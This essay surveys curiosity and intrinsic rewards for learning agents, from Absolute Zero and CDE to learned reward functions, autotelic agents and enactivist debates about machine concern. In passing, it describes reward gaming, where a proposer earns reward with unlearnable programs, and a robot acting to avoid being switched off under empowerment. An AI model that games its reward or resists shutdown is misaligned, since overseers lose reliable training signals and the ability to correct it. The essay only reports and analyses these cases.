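*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without human-written questions but keeps an outside check on the answers. The same model invents programming problems and solves them, and the correct answers are determined by running the code in Python.

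Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training started from a single program that returned its input unchanged.

For solving a problem, the model gets 1 if Python confirms its answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers. For inventing one, its reward depends on how often it can solve the problem:

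proposer's reward = 0 if it never or always succeeds, otherwise 1 − success rate

Suppose the model proposes a problem and then tries to solve it eight times. It gets no reward for the proposal if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Otherwise, the reward rises as successes become rarer, from 0.5 for four successes to 0.875 for one. The formula therefore gives the most reward for problems the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

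Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six maths tests. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on about 57,000 human-selected problems. The improvement in maths is surprising because the model had practised only on code.

Stronger models again gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. Llama 3.1, from another model family, started with much lower scores and gained only 3.2. It also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment". The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems, since all these models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

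The proposer's reward measures only how hard a problem is now, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the model can learn from the problem. If a program tossed a coin, the solver could guess its output half the time, so proposing such programs would earn a reward of 0.5 forever and teach the model nothing. To prevent this, Absolute Zero runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

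That check wouldn't catch a program that scrambles a number in a complicated but fixed way and returns 0 or 1. If the model couldn't follow the scrambling, it would have to guess, and its success rate would stay at 50 per cent. A reward for learning progress would then fade, because the model wouldn't be improving.

### A bonus for unlikely answers

Some researchers keep the reward for correct answers and add a curiosity bonus, much as engineers do for agents that play games. A 2025 method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) bases this bonus on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in its answer. The perplexity is 4 if each token had a probability of 1/4, and about 1.1 if each had a probability of 0.9.

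CDE therefore rewards roughly the opposite of what Intuitor rewards. Its bonus favours unusual lines of reasoning, which could stop a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. By itself, the bonus would also favour gibberish, since random tokens are very improbable. The reward for correct answers has to counteract this, so the weight on the bonus matters as much as it does for other curious agents.

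*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) accepts that varied answers can be useful but objects to calling this curiosity. The bonus depends on what the model writes, so it can be high even if the model finds out nothing about the world.

### Is any of this curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues identify four ingredients that recur in earlier research on artificial curiosity. The agent has a component that learns to predict its environment, and it updates this component from its current interactions. It gets reward when the updates improve its predictions, and that reward influences what it does next. If the environment doesn't determine what to predict, they add a fifth ingredient, which is that the agent chooses what to predict.

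They apply these ideas to CDE but not to all of the methods above. The table extends the test to the others.

| Ingredient | Confidence | Agreement | Absolute Zero | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict its environment | No | No | Partly | No |
| Updates those predictions as it interacts | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gets reward for improvement | No | No | No | No |
| Reward influences its actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

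All four methods have the last ingredient, but so does any form of reinforcement learning. Rewards for confidence and agreement have little else in common with curiosity. They encourage a model to give confident or consistent answers, but not to look for anything it doesn't know.

Absolute Zero comes closest. The model predicts a program's output, which means predicting how something outside it will respond, and running the program in Python can prove it wrong. The model also learns from those results, but only during training. It partly meets the fifth condition because it invents its own problems, though only within the three types its designers chose. Absolute Zero does not reward the model for getting better.

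The result of this test shouldn't count for too much, because the third ingredient is very strict. The agents that explored *Super Mario Bros.* received reward for prediction error, not for reducing it, and most people in the field would call them curious. Amayuelas and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. One of their positive examples is WorldLLM, which uses a language model to write and revise hypotheses about its environment. It worked best with prediction error as its reward, while a version using learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The strict definition is also close to that of Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors.

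The first ingredient, something outside the model that affects the reward, is the more important one. Without it, the model can increase its reward without learning anything about the world, and can end up producing output like the repeated zeros. This is a reason to distinguish Absolute Zero from rewards for confidence and agreement, even if none of them fully qualifies as curious. CDE is a mixed case because its reward for correct answers has an outside check but its curiosity bonus doesn't.

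For language-model agents, Amayuelas and colleagues also require that improvements last after the relevant text has left the context (the text the model can currently take into account). What a model learns in training lasts because training changes its weights, but most models have fixed weights while people are using them. An agent investigating a new material needs to revise its ideas after one experiment to choose the next, and earlier training can't make those revisions.

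### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can learn during use without any change to its weights, because its predictions depend on its context. If it reads that a lever opened a door, it may predict that the lever will work again. Researchers call this in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it could provide the first two ingredients, with some limits, but point out that it doesn't by itself make an agent choose actions in order to learn.

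Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to supply what was missing. They used a fixed model's predictions to calculate a reward and trained a separate policy to collect informative observations. To find out how much the model had learned from an observation, they compared its later predictions with and without that observation in the context:

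reward = Σ [log₂ p(later result, with the observation) − log₂ p(later result, without it)]

The sum runs over all later results in the sequence. If seeing one experiment raises the probability of a later result from 0.5 to 0.8, that result contributes about 0.68 bits. Observing pure noise adds nothing to the sum, because it doesn't help predict anything else.

However, this formula can count useful clues as learning. A robot that sees it is in the kitchen can predict that it will probably be there a moment later, but this teaches it nothing new about how the building works. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that in environments where each state influences the next, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions always equals the true information gain on average.

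The result is better when each trial is independent of the last, as when a scientist starts every test with a fresh sample. In that case, on average, the reward never exceeds the information gain, and it approaches the right value as the sequence of trials gets longer.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested this in three settings with independent trials: measuring an unknown function, breaking codes in the game Mastermind, and working out the rules for transforming magic stones. They also added noise. For example, Mastermind replaced any peg of one secret "evil" colour with a random one before judging the guess, which made the feedback unreliable. In all three noisy settings, a policy rewarded for surprise collected less useful information than one acting at random. Policies rewarded for learning did much better, and in the function task they matched a policy trained directly on the test of what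 the model had learned.

These experiments used small models built for each task. The proofs assume that the model updates its predictions exactly as probability theory requires, and Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that large language models often don't. An agent with a limited context would also lose its early observations as new ones replaced them, so it might get reward for learning the same thing twice.

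## Who chooses what the agent finds rewarding?

All the agents described so far compute their own reward, but they do it with formulas that people wrote. People decided that the agent exploring *Montezuma's Revenge* should get more reward for an unfamiliar room than for a familiar one, and that the agent balancing a pole should be rewarded for having options. These agents are like a student who marks her own exam with the teacher's answer key.

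This is a serious objection to calling an intrinsic reward the agent's own. The mathematics of reinforcement learning can't settle it because, as Barto points out, the theory doesn't specify what generates the reward signal. Barto's textbook with Richard Sutton describes the signal as the designer's way of telling a robot what to achieve, which would make a curiosity bonus another instruction from the designer.

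### Marking one's own work

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from whether the criteria for success come from the agent itself. The table shows how they classify the main approaches to AI.

| Approach | Does the system evaluate its own behaviour? | Do the criteria come from the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labelled examples | No | No |
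| Language models | No | No |
| Classical planning | Only by checking whether it has met fixed conditions | No |
| Control systems | Yes, by how far they are from a target now | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including by delayed consequences | No |
| Intrinsic motivation and goal discovery | Yes | Less fixed in advance, but not fully |

A car's cruise control keeps track of how far the car is from the speed the driver chose. A reinforcement-learning agent can do more, because it can learn from much later events that an action was a mistake, but somebody still chose its reward function.

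The verdict on language models seems too harsh for some newer methods. A model that trains on its own confidence scores its answers without any outside signal, which is at least a crude form of self-evaluation. But researchers chose confidence as the measure, so they still decide what the model finds rewarding.

It is harder to say who chooses the reward when an agent's motivation is intrinsic. If an agent is rewarded for learning progress, the activities it finds rewarding depend on what it has already learned, so its designer can't list them in advance. But the designer wrote the rule that turns learning into reward, and that rule stays the same.

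According to Rafiee and Sutton, a fully autonomous agent would need criteria that arise from its own organisation, just as an animal's criteria arise from its need to stay alive. They conclude that no current method achieves this.

### Searching for a reward function

A designer doesn't have to write the reward function by hand. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent spends its life learning to get more reward. The outer search tries different reward functions and keeps the one whose agents do best by a separate measure, called fitness:

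best reward function = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns only from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), which applies the same framework, calls the goal of the outer search the objective reward and the signal the agent receives the subjective reward.

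The obvious choice for r is to reward the agent whenever its fitness goes up. This is one of the candidates, so the best reward function does at least as well on fitness. The question is whether it does better, and if so, what else it rewards.

### Boxes

Singh and colleagues simulated an agent in a 36-cell grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the four outer corners held boxes, which stayed in place throughout the agent's life. To eat, the agent had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

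The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table gives the best reward function found for each version.

| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
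|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so both reward functions favour opening boxes. Under the second, opening a box while hungry still gives a negative reward, but every other hungry state gives a lower one. The agent therefore kept opening boxes during the first half of its life, when there was nothing to eat. By the time food appeared, it already knew how to get to the boxes.

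An agent that received reward only for eating had no such reason to practise. Even when food was available, it tended to loiter near one box, waiting for the box to close. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer, so the agent could have eaten more by going back and forth. An agent with the best reward function did that. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but didn't stop to eat.

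The best reward function based on eating alone also made the agent explore, although it contained no term for novelty. The function gave a slightly negative reward for hunger. The agent started life with predictions close to zero for every action, so anything it tried while hungry soon looked worse than something it hadn't tried.

### Worms

The other experiment used a grid of nine cells arranged in three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the far end of one corridor. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two, and the agent couldn't see it without going there. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

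This agent planned its actions with a world model. The model was flawed because it used only the agent's current observations, and so didn't account for which corridors the agent had already checked. As a result, it predicted worms in places where the agent had found them before.

The reward function had two parts, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the agent hadn't done recently:

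reward = β_F × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The part in brackets is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two and 0.9 if it was ten. The outer search chose the two weights.

| Reward | Weight on eating (β_F) | Weight on doing something not done recently (β_c) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
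| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. With the best weights, an action the agent hadn't taken for ten steps earned about 0.89, roughly six times the reward for having just eaten. Yet the agent with these weights ate over 370 times as many worms as the one rewarded only for eating. The reward for novelty kept it checking all three corridors despite its faulty world model.

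Singh and colleagues think that intrinsic rewards often compensate for an agent's limitations. An agent with unlimited time, a perfect learning algorithm and a stable environment that it could fully observe would eventually do well with a reward for fitness alone. Real agents have short lives and incomplete information, so they benefit from being rewarded for activities that tend to increase their fitness later.

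The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about people. They asked why humans value anything other than having descendants, since only descendants count in evolution. They answered that a creature that understood cause and effect perfectly would do best to value only descendants, but one that doesn't will do better if it also values things like eating and sex.

Both experiments show that an outer search can select a reward for curiosity or play when fitness depends only on food. But the experimenters gave the search only a few possible rewards to choose from. In the worm experiment, they included a reward for doing something new because they expected it to help, and the search only had to find the weights. In the boxes experiment, they adjusted the chance of a box closing so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. Novelty ended up with an impressive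 amount of weight, but the agents didn't come up with the idea of rewarding it.

### Learning the formula

Trying every candidate is practical only for simple reward functions. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the reward function. The network received the agent's whole life history, including its extrinsic rewards, and produced a number at each step, which was the only reward the agent learned from. The outer process then gradually adjusted the network to increase the total extrinsic reward over the agent's life.

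To know which way to adjust the network, the outer process has to work out how a change in reward would affect the agent's eventual score. It uses the chain rule:

effect of reward on score = effect of reward on policy × effect of policy on score

The learning algorithm determines how a slightly different reward would have changed the policy. Researchers can then use the agent's results to estimate how that change in policy would affect its score. Combining the two gives a meta-gradient, which estimates how changing the reward would affect the score. Because a life can include thousands of policy updates, Zheng and colleagues traced the effects through only a limited number of them and used another network to estimate the score for the rest of the agent's life.

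They tested the method in four small worlds. After training the reward network over many lives, they used it to train new agents that began with random policies.

- In a set of empty rooms, an invisible goal stayed in one place throughout each life. The learned reward sent the agent to places it hadn't visited until it found the goal, and from then on encouraged it to go straight there.
- In a room with three objects, A could be good or bad, B was never good and C was never bad. The learned reward discouraged the agent from going to B, got it to try both A and C, and then favoured whichever was better.
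- In a harder version, the agent needed a key before it could open a box containing a reward. With the learned reward, it explored almost as well as a strategy designed by hand. With only the extrinsic reward, it did not learn to open any box.
- In the last world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent less committed to its current favourite and quicker to change.

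These results are better evidence for emergent curiosity than those of the earlier searches. The network learned to reward visits to new places when that was useful, although nobody had given it a count of visits or a formula for novelty. In the empty rooms, it beat a standard count-based bonus, which kept the agent exploring after it had found the only goal.

The network's memory was essential, and the length of time over which it was trained to increase the score was also essential in three of the four worlds. Trying object A may earn −1 in the present episode, but learning that A is bad helps in every later one. An outer process that counts only the present episode will penalise trying A.

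A learned reward can also help a different agent. Zheng and colleagues swapped the commands for left and right and for up and down, gave some agents diagonal moves, and gave others a different learning algorithm. New agents still benefited from the reward, because it depended on where they ended up and not on which command took them there. Policies already learned by another method, RL², did better in the original worlds but worked poorly after the commands were swapped, because a policy stores how to act rather than what is worth doing.

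Newer methods follow the same general plan. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) develops a way to update a learned intrinsic reward for any reinforcement-learning agent, whereas the usual meta-gradient works only with a particular type. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two agents that train together. One acts, while the other watches it, supplies extra reward, and learns by reinforcement to improve the first agent's score on the task. In *From Data to Rewards* (2025), the outer process selects the reward that makes a model best fit a set of observed data.

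A more accurate objection than "someone always writes the formula" is that someone chose what the reward is for. No person wrote the reward that sends Zheng and colleagues' agent into an unvisited room, and it might be hard to read that rule off the network's weights. But the researchers chose the score that the outer process is designed to increase. Their paper defines extrinsic reward as the one that captures the designer's preferences, and intrinsic reward as a signal that helps the agent learn.

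### Evolution as the outer process

Human drives also came from an outer process, evolution. We inherited the pleasures of food, sex and exploring because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. Nobody chooses to like sugar, but we still say that the liking is ours. These pleasures persist even when they no longer serve reproduction. Couples using contraception still want sex, and a retired man can still enjoy learning the piano.

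The fact that a reward function came from outside an agent doesn't by itself show that the agent has no concerns of its own. Evolution selected human drives, yet those drives still belong to the people who have them. Anyone who argues that a robot's curiosity isn't its own because a designer chose it needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a child, whose curiosity was also selected by an outside process.

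On the usual account, evolution has no purposes. Some genes became more common because their carriers left more offspring, and nobody planned for children to be curious. Engineers, however, make a robot curious because they want it to do something useful. They can also choose what counts as fitness. Singh and colleagues chose eating, and they remark that they could just as well have counted offspring.

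This difference is real, but it may not decide whether a drive is the agent's own. Farmers deliberately bred border collies to herd sheep, yet few people would say that a collie's urge to herd is therefore only the farmer's. Or suppose that two robots are identical in every part, but an engineer designed one and blind selection produced the other. They would behave in the same way for the same internal reasons. If one had a concern of its own, the other presumably would too, unless having a concern depends on an agent's history as well as on how it works now.

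Collie breeders started with an animal that already got hungry and could be hurt, and they changed what it enjoyed, whereas engineers start with a machine that has no needs. The collie example shows that an animal can still have concerns after people shape it for their own purposes, but it gives no reason to think that a reward function can create concerns in a machine.

Having a designer makes a clearer difference to who controls an agent's reward than to whether the reward is the agent's own. Natural selection can't change a living person's drives, but an engineer can change the weight on an agent's curiosity or replace its reward function. Engineers can also limit how far a learned reward may drift. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, an outer process learns the reward for a walking robot but has to keep it close to one that people wrote,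 so that the learned reward stays reliable and easy to interpret.

### Agents that pick their goals

The objection also applies to autotelic agents, which set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them, because their designers usually supply the set of possible goals and the rule for choosing among them. A robot might choose to spend the morning learning to stack two blocks. But if every possible goal is an arrangement of ten blocks, it can't choose to open the door instead. And if its designers replace a preference for learning progress with a preference for rare arrangements, it will choose differently.

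An agent whose goals are sentences may come up with a goal that no designer had thought of, but it still needs a way to decide which goal to try next. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, went further by letting the reward functions themselves change. Their method trains one neural reward function after another to reward increasingly complex behaviour, and simulated robots learned front flips and one-legged running this way. The researchers did not specify that the robots should learn front flips, but they did supply the rule for producing the next reward function.

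Sigaud and colleagues want the agent's independence to stay incomplete. They trace the word "autonomous" to the Greek for making one's own rules, and argue that an agent that did so with no regard for human needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They accept the weaker autonomy of autotelic agents because it leaves room for teaching. A teacher could influence such an agent by changing how it represents or picks goals, which are the parts that keep it from being fully independent.

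Yamada (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. An agent with weak autonomy chooses how to pursue goals that someone else has set, while one with strong autonomy also sets its own goals and values and can revise them. Yamada connects strong autonomy with Immanuel Kant's idea that a moral agent gives itself laws. Autotelic agents fall between the two, since they choose their goals but not the values they use to choose them.

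Yamada proposes reaching strong autonomy through a component that can rebuild the agent's evaluation criteria. The proposal is theoretical, and it runs into a regress because the agent needs some standard for deciding which new criteria are better. If its designers supplied that standard, the objection applies to the standard too. If the agent has no such standard, the change is arbitrary, which doesn't seem to make the new criteria any more its own.

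People face the same regress. Someone who decides to care less about being popular and more about being honest relies on other values to decide, and if she traces those back far enough, she will reach some she never chose. Requiring an agent to have chosen all of its standards would therefore rule out everyone. A more reasonable test is whether an agent can use some of its standards to criticise and change others. People can do this, although not always easily. A typical autotelic agent constantly changes its goals but can't question the rule it uses to pick them.

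Children also get many of their standards from other people. Sigaud and colleagues describe how parents talk a child through a task, and how the child then starts giving herself similar guidance, first aloud and eventually silently. By then she is judging her own work by standards she learned from her parents, though she may later reject some of them. An autotelic agent could similarly pick up goals from a teacher, but it could reject its rule for choosing goals only if its designers had made that rule open to revision.

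## Does reward the agent computes make anything matter to it?

Enactivists think that a robot, unlike a collie, has no life to maintain. They hold that cognition arises in the activity of a living system that keeps itself alive, and that nothing can matter to a machine that would go on existing whatever it did. If they are right, a machine can't come to care about anything just by computing its own reward, no matter what the formula rewards or who chose it.

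Enactivists call something that matters to the agent itself a concern. Whether the agent also feels anything is a separate question.

### An input called thirst

A designer can easily give a robot something that looks like a need. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss the researcher Domenico Parisi's example of a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke consider it a metaphor at best to say that the robot wants a drink. If an engineer renamed the thirst input "channel 2", the robot would behave exactly as before, so the label means something only to the people who read it.

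In their view, a value signal only complicates the rule that turns sensor readings into movements. The thirsty robot's rule is more complicated than a thermostat's, but the extra complexity doesn't turn the designer's goal into the robot's own. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar point about programs that reason with facts. He argued that the facts mean nothing to the program, and that telling it which ones are relevant just gives it more facts.

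The same objection applies to curiosity. Random network distillation, for example, only gives the learner a number. Calling that number a curiosity reward doesn't make the agent curious, just as calling an input "thirst" doesn't make a robot thirsty. Letting an outer process pick the reward wouldn't answer the objection, because Froese and Ziemke regard a standard as external whether a designer wrote it or an evolutionary algorithm produced it. Their objection is therefore broader than the complaint that somebody chose the formula.

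By itself, though, this argument would also imply that nothing matters to animals. A brain also turns sensory signals into movements, and renaming the neurons involved in thirst wouldn't stop anyone from being thirsty. Enactivists need to explain what an animal has that the robot doesn't.

### Having to act in order to exist

Their explanation comes largely from Hans Jonas, who studied under Martin Heidegger and wrote about what distinguishes living things. Jonas considered a torpedo that steers towards its target. It has sensors and a motor, but it exists whether or not it is running. An organism has to stay active to exist at all and, as Jonas put it, "threatened with extinction, it is concerned in existing."

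Froese and Ziemke call a system constitutively autonomous if it consists of processes that produce and sustain one another, and so keep it in existence as a distinct unit under conditions that would otherwise break it up. A living cell is an example. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its molecules, including those of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. If either fails, so does the other, and the contents drift away.

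This gives the cell a standard of its own. Sugar is good for it because sugar helps it continue to exist, and strong acid is bad for it because acid could destroy it. This would be true even if nobody had ever looked at a cell. A robot, by contrast, is still the same robot after someone switches it off. Froese and Ziemke conclude that nothing matters to current AI systems.

Jonas's contrast is incomplete, because a candle flame also exists only as long as it keeps burning. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so its processes sustain one another. Yet few people would say that anything matters to a flame. One difference between a flame and an organism is that the flame does nothing to avoid a draught.

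### Better and worse

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added a requirement that would exclude the flame. A system that merely keeps itself going has only one standard, which is whether it still exists. It couldn't treat one survivable situation as better than another, and if an event destroyed it, there would be nothing left for the event to be bad for.

The extra requirement is adaptivity. An adaptive system near the limits of what it can survive can tell whether it is moving towards or away from them, and can turn a dangerous trend into a safe one. Suppose a cell survives between 5 and 40 degrees. It may be safer at 38 degrees and cooling than at 36 and warming fast. A merely robust cell would tolerate the warming until it reached 40 degrees and died, but an adaptive cell would swim somewhere cooler before then. It would therefore treat some survivable temperatures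 as worse than others, which enactivists call sense-making.

### Two principles for building a machine

Froese and Ziemke turned these ideas into two design principles for AI:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
- The system must be able to actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

Engineers could satisfy the second principle without the first. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot, from a paper by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. The robot would then fail whenever it crossed the middle, but crossing would matter only to the experimenter. By contrast, nobody chose the cell's limit of 40 degrees, and the cell stops existing beyond it.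 Froese and Ziemke therefore consider both principles necessary for sense-making, but they don't claim that the two are enough to make something an agent with its own purposes.

They call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI. To satisfy it, engineers would have to set up conditions in which a system forms and maintains itself, rather than decide what it consists of, as they do when they assemble a robot. Artificial evolution doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs ready-made individuals to select from.

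The weakest point in the theory is the link between precariousness and concern. Froese and Ziemke admit that the link isn't logically necessary and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it produces. Every creature that clearly has concerns is precarious, which supports their view. But those creatures also have brains that learn from reward, so the same evidence supports theories based on reward.

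Suppose a treatment made a woman impossible to kill, so that she no longer had to eat or avoid injury. She would presumably still care about her daughter. An enactivist could reply that something else about her is still precarious, such as the pattern of activity in her nervous system. Froese and Ziemke allow that nervous systems and even societies can be autonomous. But if a pattern of activity can count, it is harder to rule out a pattern inside a computer. Enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

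### From empowerment to concern

In 2016, Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argued that an agent could satisfy both principles by maximising its empowerment, the most information that its actions could carry into its later observations. Their argument has five steps:

1. Empowerment depends only on how the agent's own actions affect its own sensors. The formula doesn't mention a task, and it works for any kind of body.
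2. An agent has to act and observe in order to get energy and materials. If its empowerment is zero, nothing it does makes a difference it can detect, so it can't recover without help. Zero therefore marks the limit of its viability.
3. By keeping its empowerment above zero, an agent preserves its ability to keep it above zero. It maintains the organisation that does the maintaining, as the first design principle requires.
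4. An agent that maximises empowerment can also tell better states from worse ones before it reaches zero, as the second principle requires.
5. If such an agent leads a precarious existence, whatever its empowerment makes relevant is therefore of genuine concern to it.

Guckelsberger and Salge illustrate how an agent tells better states from worse ones with the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. Suppose it has 2 bits of empowerment anywhere on the bridge and none once the wind blows it off. If the chance of being blown off in the next step is 1 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent at the edge, its expected empowerment is 1.98 bits in the middle and 1.6 at the edge. The agent is always either on the bridge or off it, but the difference in expected empowerment still gives it a reason to keep to the middle.

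Guckelsberger and Salge also think empowerment has an advantage over more specific needs because it reflects everything the agent needs in order to act. A switched-off robot may have a full battery, but it has no empowerment, so looking after one quantity, such as energy, isn't enough to keep the whole system working. In an earlier simulation, agents that maximised empowerment survived even when energy was very scarce.

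The conclusion about concern also depends on whether Froese and Ziemke are right about what concern requires. Guckelsberger and Salge try to show that empowerment meets the two principles, but leave open whether meeting them is enough.

### Testing the steps

Even if the formula doesn't mention a task, its results still depend on settings that the designer chooses. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that empowerment doesn't truly emerge from the agent in this case, but argue that it is still "sufficiently intrinsic" because the agent's existence is precarious. Their argument therefore depends mostly on that precariousness.

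An agent with no empowerment can sometimes recover by itself. Someone who faints can't act or observe anything for a short time, so her empowerment over the next few seconds is zero, yet she usually comes round without help. Her heart and lungs are still acting on her body, but to count this, the calculation would have to use the actions and observations of her organs, which are quite different from those of a person walking around. Conversely, a man who has swallowed a slow poison with no antidote can still walk and talk, so his empowerment over the next minute is high although nothing can save him. Looking further ahead would correct both figures, but the formula doesn't determine how far to look.

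Robots are a bigger problem for the argument. A robot has no empowerment while it is off, but someone can switch it on again a week later and it will carry on as before. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge this, and they distinguish an agent that can't recover by itself from one that has lost its organisation so completely that nobody can restore it. They call the second condition information-theoretic death. They add that a robot will eventually decay if it stays off for good, but the same is true of an unused bicycle. Jonas contrasted things that have to act in order to exist with things that don't, and a robot in storage, like the bicycle, is of the second kind.

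An agent that preserves its ability to preserve itself doesn't necessarily produce itself, either. Suppose a bank closes any account whose balance falls to zero, and a program invests the money in one account to keep the balance up. By keeping the balance above zero, the program preserves its ability to go on doing so, but it doesn't produce the bank, the account or itself. Unlike a cell, which makes its own parts, a robot that avoids being switched off may never make or repair any of its own.

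The argument also assumes a boundary between the agent and the world. By definition, a self-producing system must constitute itself as a distinct unit, but Guckelsberger and Salge concede that they haven't shown that the agent creates this boundary. They consider it an advantage that empowerment works with any boundary. But if we calculated it for a robot, for the robot's arm, and for the robot together with its charging station, we couldn't tell from the three results which of these has a concern, if any of them does. Their conclusion still describes agents driven by empowerment as autopoietic, or self-producing, which is more than they have shown.

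Guckelsberger and Salge themselves point out the most important gap, that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent precarious. Enactivists would say that an agent that has to keep producing itself to exist has something at stake whatever its reward, and a reward for empowerment won't put any other agent in that position. Empowerment could still help a precarious agent tell which situations are getting worse, as the bridge example shows fairly well, but that is a much smaller role than making things matter to a machine in the first place.

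### Goals without life

Other philosophers think a program can have goals without being alive or similar to a living thing. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning really are agents because of how they learned.

Butlin starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Seeing one puts its visual system in a certain state, and the bird learns to peck when in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske concludes that the pecking is an action, governed by something like a belief. Butlin objects that this theory counts too many behaviors as actions. The program AlexNet learned in a similar way to answer "panda" when given a picture of a panda, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

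AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, what a system does now affects the situation it will face later, and its learning takes this into account. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. It adjusted its estimates according to this error:

error = R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the return DQN predicts for taking action a in state s. R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′,a′) is the return it predicts for the best action in the next state. Suppose DQN has learned that opening a certain door earns 10 points. It then picks up the key to that door, which earns no reward, and its estimate for that action is still 0. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9, so DQN raises the estimate. In time it will pick up the key because doing so leads to the 10 points.

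According to Butlin, to be an agent and have a goal, a system must have learned to select its actions through a process that is sensitive to their consequences and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. This learning history sets a standard by which the system succeeds or fails, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. The heart has a function but no goal, so it isn't an agent.

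Butlin answers the charge that a machine's goals exist only in its designer's mind by imagining two programs. The first learns by reinforcement, so the consequences of its moves shape what it learns. The second is trained to copy the first by being shown the right move for each situation. It could play just as well, but any talk of what its moves were for would only be an interpretation, because its learning took no account of their consequences.

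Butlin's account makes agency depend on a history of learning, which has some odd results. He accepts that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first because it would have learned nothing. Enactivists would say it was an agent from the start because it was keeping itself alive. On Butlin's account, an untrained network isn't an agent either, but it gradually becomes one as it learns and remains one if its designers later stop it from learning.

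A curiosity-driven game player should pass Butlin's test. If it learns to cross a familiar corridor to reach an unfamiliar room at the other end, it is choosing actions for what they lead to, and it makes no difference whether the reward comes from the score or from novelty. The robot dog is a less clear case, because it mostly chose whatever kind of action it had recently learned most from. Butlin doesn't generally count a program as an agent if it only learns which option gives the most reward, without using one choice to set up the next.

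Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a world model to search through possible futures can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons.

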